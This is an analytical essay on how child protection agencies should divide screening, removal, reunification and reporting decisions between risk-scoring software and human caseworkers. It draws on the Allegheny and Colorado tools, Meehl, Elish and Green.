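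Inconsistent decisions are harmful in themselves. If a visit depends on which team reads the report, nobody can give the family or the child a defensible reason for the decision. Human screeners also miss a great deal. According to a calculation in the 2025 version of *Better Together*, most children in California whose maltreatment was first confirmed by an investigator between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those earlier reports may have given no grounds for a visit, but the figure makes it hard to treat unaided human judgment as the safe choice.

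In *Recognize*, an advocacy group's report supporting risk models, Brodsky (2026) associates Los Angeles County's model with a 23% fall in deaths and near-deaths and a fall of about 20% in repeat referrals. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model caused the falls. Even Brodsky wants trained professionals to make every final decision, partly to preserve accountability, so the dispute is about how much weight they should give the score.

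Meehl himself also limited the evidence for formulas to questions with a short list of possible answers, data that a machine can read, and success measured on average. "Will a court remove this child within two years?" is a question of this kind. "What would make this boy safe tonight?" is an open question, and Meehl thought experts indispensable for those. Recht adds that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that staff who defer too often to formulas lose the expertise they would need to notice.

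### An ethical defence of the Allegheny tool

Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, it asked two academics, Auckland's Tim Dare and Berkeley's Eileen Gambrill, to review the ethics. The county's Department of Human Services calls them independent, but the developers' report lists both in the consortium that won the contract to build the tool. Their argument should still be considered on its merits.

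The ethical case for using a screening tool rests on comparing it with the alternatives. Screeners already make decisions about families every day, and every method makes mistakes, so the question is whether the tool's mistakes are worse. A more accurate method stigmatises fewer harmless families and leaves fewer children in danger. Dare and Gambrill found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument, and thought that declining to use it would raise ethical problems too.

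They also thought the timing of the score mattered. Scoring every baby at birth would mean searching the records of families nobody had raised concerns about. After a call, the county has some reason to look, and a diligent screener could already have opened the same records.

On race, they contrasted the tool with predictive policing. If police have stopped young Black men too often, a model built on those stops will lead to officers stopping them again. In Allegheny, a high score leads to a visit to find out whether the family really is at risk and to offer help, which can correct the bias in the data.

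This is the weakest step, because it assumes that the visit is mainly help. A caseworker may bring childcare, but may also put the mother's name on a registry or begin the process of removing her children. A family that the score wrongly flagged has to go through the investigation to correct the error.

Dare and Gambrill attached conditions to their approval. The county had to train staff to expect errors, keep monitoring the tool, make its response as supportive and unintrusive as possible, and pay for services that work. It must not use the tool to cut child protection budgets. They drew on a World Health Organization principle that nobody should screen for a condition without having a treatment for it, and asked what good it does to diagnose more asthma if no effective treatment follows. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed that prediction was only one element, but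 replied that its immediate concern was choosing the right children to investigate, and that the investigation was itself the intervention. This only partly answers the question about treatment. The defence of the tool holds only while the conditions are met, so a county that kept the tool but cut its family services would lose that defence, however accurate the scores.

### Facts that no record holds

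One argument for leaving judgments to people is that the tool lacks relevant facts, and some screeners make this argument themselves. According to an evaluation published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, half of the county's screeners were confident in an early survey that the tool could assess risk accurately. The doubters worried that it ignored a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

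Much of this argument will weaken. A county could record which services are working. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records, and that machines can read a growing range of data. A screener has only the caller's words and the files, and a model can read both. If the only reason for keeping screening with people were that they know about the stove, that reason would no longer hold once a tested model could find the detail about the stove in the nurse's report.

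The argument is much stronger where someone still has to collect the facts. Before 2016, Allegheny's staff could not close a discretionary referral about a household with a child under seven without a field screen, a short check on the child's safety before any full investigation. The developers found that staff were more inclined to screen out Black children than white children when the rule required a field screen, and more inclined to screen them in when it did not. The two groups differ in age, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that new information replaced some assumptions.

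But when the county launched the tool, it narrowed the age rule to children aged three and under and let staff order more field screens at their discretion. Under the new rule, the six-year-old would get a mandatory check only because of his sister. A county that can afford either a better model or more visits should compare the two, because a model can only reweigh information that someone has already recorded.

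In principle, an agency could make even home visits unnecessary by recording far more about how families live. Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026) reports that Aislinn Conrad, a researcher and former child protection investigator, thinks agencies should use AI to find housing, childcare and services for families, not to increase surveillance. Poor families would face most of the added surveillance, so giving a model more information does not by itself justify it.

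### Whether stepping in would help

*Compounding Injustice* (2020) describes an argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that policy researchers have focused too much on causes, when prediction alone can settle many questions, such as whether to carry an umbrella to work. A forecast is enough in that case because people already know what an umbrella does in the rain, but they know much less about what an investigation does for a particular family.

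The quantity that matters is a difference between two risks:

benefit of a visit = P(harm without a visit) − P(harm with a visit)

Suppose that among families of one kind, 40% of children will come to harm without a visit and 38% with one, because the agency has no effective help to offer. Among families of another kind, the figures are 15% and 5%, because the main problem is night-time childcare and the agency can arrange it. A risk score would rank the first kind higher even if it forecast harm perfectly, but 100 visits to those families would protect two children, while 100 visits to the second kind would protect ten.

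In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose that agencies answer a series of questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate before they build a tool. For a hotline score, one of those questions should be whether anyone knows that acting on a high score does good. The Colorado trial is the best evidence that it can do good, but the benefit came from teams choosing differently among families with similar scores, not from visiting the highest scorers more often.

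Better software could take over part of this judgment. If an agency had too few childcare places and gave them out by lottery, a model could estimate which families gained most. No court would remove children by lottery, so the evidence on removal will stay weaker and more open to dispute.

Workers don't necessarily know what helps either, since they seldom learn how their past decisions turned out. But a caseworker can change the options. She can ask the mother whether anyone could stay overnight, call the aunt, and learn that she would come if someone paid her bus fare. This work is closer to the open questions Meehl left to experts than to the forecasts he gave to formulas.

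### How many needless visits a missed child is worth

Every threshold contains a view about which mistake is worse. Let M be the harm of failing to visit a child who needs it, V the harm of a needless visit, and p the probability that the child needs a visit. Visiting does less expected harm than staying away when pM is greater than (1 − p)V, which means when:

p > V / (M + V)

Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to visit thousands of families, because they weigh the two errors differently. If one thinks that failing to visit a child who needs help is nine times as bad as a needless visit, they should send a caseworker whenever the probability that the child needs help exceeds 10%. If the other thinks it is only four times as bad, their threshold should be 20%.

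Better prediction leaves fewer families near the line, but it doesn't settle this, because M and V are values and can't be derived from any number of past cases. Recht similarly argues that, in Meehl's contest as a whole, the best procedure follows mechanically once everyone agrees how to score the answers, so much of the judgment lies in choosing how to score them.

This is a permanent reason for people to decide, but it doesn't support leaving the decision to each screener. If one screener privately applies the 10% rule and her colleague applies the 20% rule, a family's treatment depends on who handles its file. Officials who answer to voters should choose the threshold once, in public, after hearing from parents and from adults who were in care as children. Many agencies have already set a threshold without saying so, for example by budgeting for enough caseworkers to visit 300 of every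 1,000 referred families.

### Who answers for the decision

A parent who asks why a caseworker is at the door wants to know the agency's actual reasons, and wants someone who can change the decision if those reasons are wrong. Software will supply more of the reasons over time. It can already list which records raised a score, and a language model can write a fluent justification, though it could write an equally fluent one for the opposite decision. But however much software improves, it will not be able to testify under oath or be fired.

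In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) explains how this reason for keeping a person can go wrong. In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the designers of the control room, or to the managers who had put up with clogged pipes for weeks. Elish calls a person in the operators' position a moral crumple zone, because they protect the system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash.

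Allegheny's screeners were in a similar position while the fault was sending false zeros to the model. If a child had died after a low score, an inquiry would have found a screener's name on the decision and might have asked why she trusted the score. She could have opened the file, but she had no way of knowing that a database query had failed.

Green (2021) objects more broadly to laws that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. Research suggests that people oversee algorithms poorly, and the promise of oversight then makes faulty tools look acceptable, which lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Yet a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in American government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). A commentary in FedScoop warns that a reviewer can satisfy an oversight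 requirement without the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

The evidence from child protection is somewhat more favorable to human overseers than Green expected. Allegheny's screeners did not follow wrong scores blindly, and Colorado's teams, when given a score, did about as well as the score probably would have done alone. But both groups could check the score against the original records.

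To oversee a score rather than just sign off on it, a worker therefore needs the original evidence, enough time to read it, and the authority to disagree without having to fight for it. She also needs to learn later how her overrides turned out, which turns Meehl's demand into a form of training. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave its staff mixed messages about their authority. It wrote that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgment, but it labelled the highest scores "mandatory". When evaluators found that staff had screened in only 61% of those referrals, the county said it would work with screeners to understand why. The county may have been curious, but a screener could easily have taken this as a complaint.

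Even a well-supported worker can't see a fault that shows up only across thousands of cases, and she can't switch the tool off. Green would move the main burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. For a screening tool, a test with altered scores could supply the evidence about oversight.

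People should be held responsible for what they control, so the developer should answer for the data feed, the director for the threshold and the workload, and the screener for what she could see. The privacy regulator in Victoria took this approach to the court report written with ChatGPT when it found that the department, and not just the worker, had failed to take reasonable steps. Accountability will therefore always require people, but it does not necessarily require a front-line worker to decide every case.

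### A hearing before a person

Dawes once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. Dawes's answer was that they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. He thought being fair to people mattered more than meeting them, and he called it unethical conceit to believe that a half-hour conversation reveals more than years of grades.

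This argument about forecasting is hard to fault. But a mother in court is disputing a jail term that was someone else's, offering her sister's help, and arguing that what happened on four nights doesn't justify taking her children. She isn't asking the judge to guess her character from her manner. She can change the facts the judge considers, the options available, and sometimes the question to be decided. A rejected applicant can also apply elsewhere, whereas the court may be about to end the mother's legal tie to her son.

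Software could do part of this too. A language model could record her objections at any hour and in her own language, check them against the file and flag the wrong jail term, perhaps giving them more time than an overworked official would. The remaining reason to involve a person is the moral claim that people who use force to separate a child from a parent should first have to face them both and listen. That claim doesn't depend on whether people decide more accurately than software, but someone who cares only about how children fare could reject it if software ever made clearly better decisions.

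The claim is strongest for removal and reunification. It doesn't justify having a person screen hotline calls, because screeners never hear from the family.

### Whether the agency should have the power at all

Some critics think that asking which judgments should stay with people is the wrong starting point. Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar, has long argued that the child welfare system polices poor and Black families, and that the United States should abolish it and support those families directly. On that view, a caseworker who takes a child because the family is poor does the same wrong whether she relied on a score, a checklist or her own instinct, and keeping a human in charge may make that wrong look more respectable.

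This argument is stronger because the system affects so many children. *Better Together* cites an estimate that 37% of American children go through an investigation before they are adults.

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group with Roberts on its board, makes a similar criticism of Allegheny. The share of referrals that the county investigated had been falling, but it stopped falling after the tool arrived. The racial gap in opened cases narrowed mainly because the county opened more cases on white families, whereas NCCPR would have preferred that it treat Black families more like white ones. Removals rose from about 1,000 a year to 1,200 in 2017, the tool's first full year, but fell to 1,019 in 2018 with the tool still in use. The rise is therefore weak evidence against the tool, and NCCPR concedes that it doesn't know whether the tool contributed.

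NCCPR also suspects that investigators are more inclined to find something wrong when they know an algorithm probably sent them. That could inflate any accuracy measure based on investigators' decisions, but it can't easily explain fewer hospital visits for injuries in Colorado.

The abolitionist argument is weakest for children whom nobody else protects. The girl in Louisville who weighed 22 pounds needed someone with the power to enter her home, and money for her household might not have been enough. It also matters who exercises that power while it exists. NCCPR itself welcomed the screeners' habit of "standing up to the algorithm" as the best news in the county's evaluation.

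The argument still affects how an agency should use its software. A model that finds families who need childcare could send them an offer they are free to refuse, without involving an investigator. If the same model were connected to the hotline, it would extend the agency's reach, however carefully a person read its output. Conrad similarly recommends looking for resources instead of risks, and Iowa Now reports her view that families should know why an algorithm flagged them and be able to contest the result.

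### Ten judgments

The answers below assume that the agency keeps its present powers and that software continues to improve.

| Judgment | What software may do | What a person must do | How contested, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in | Rank referrals and propose a visit for the highest scores | Read the allegation, and have real freedom to close the referral with a written reason | Moderately. A default makes decisions more consistent, but it also makes wrong scores harder to resist |
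| Screening out | Suggest which referrals to close, and search closed ones for missed danger | Read the caller's words before closing | Highly. This step is easy to automate, and its errors are the hardest to see |
| Setting the threshold | Show how many children each threshold would flag and miss | Choose it in public and answer for it to voters | Hardly at all on who should choose, but fiercely on where the line should go |
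| Safety assessment | Bring up earlier reports and prompt the caseworker with questions | See the children and the home, and decide whether the danger is immediate | Little. Someone has to collect the facts |
| Removal | Find documents and check dates | The caseworker justifies it, and a judge hears the family and decides on evidence about these children | Little on the judge's role. More on whether the family's lawyer should see a score |
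| Reunification | Track visits, completed tasks and court deadlines | Hear the parents and child, and judge what has changed | Little on the decision. More on the tracking, since a plan may be out of date |
| Foster matching | Search for suitable homes and suggest several | Ask the child and the carers, then choose | Moderately. A model could learn which matches last, but a shortage of homes may leave little to choose from |
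| Case notes | Transcribe, and draft the factual parts | Write down her own view of the danger first, then correct the draft | Highly. The time saved is large, and few studies count the errors |
| File summaries | Find and quote passages, and build a timeline | Read the original pages before any decision that could harm a child or break up a family | Highly. Reading the pages uses up much of the time that the summary saved |
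| Court reports | Check dates, names and contradictions | Write the assessment, and be able to defend every sentence | Moderately. Some would allow a full draft if a person checks it |

Case notes and court reports differ in degree. A note records what people said, and the mother can dispute it the following week. A court report interprets the facts for a judge, and the doll in the Victorian report showed that a draft can describe every object correctly and still misinterpret what it means. A caseworker who wrote the assessment herself has at least had to decide what she thinks before a lawyer questions her.

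Foster matching is the judgment most likely to move towards software, because an agency can measure whether a placement lasts and can test the software's suggestions in a trial. The agency also chooses the placement after a court has heard the family. The main information missing from a database is what the child wants, and somebody can ask the child that.

People should keep the decision to screen out a referral for now, because a wrongly closed referral may go unnoticed until the child is in hospital. A caseworker sent on a needless visit, by contrast, can discover the mistake within days. Automating the decision is appealing because most closed referrals are harmless, no family complains when nobody visits, and a model could clear them in seconds. But it would save less labor than it seems. If someone spent ten minutes reading each of the roughly 57,000 referrals that Kentucky screened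 out in 2022, the work would take 9,500 hours, or about six people's working year. If a language model proved better than those six people at finding the dangerous referrals, in a test that used outcomes from outside the agency, the state could reasonably have them read only the referrals the model was unsure about and a random sample of the rest.
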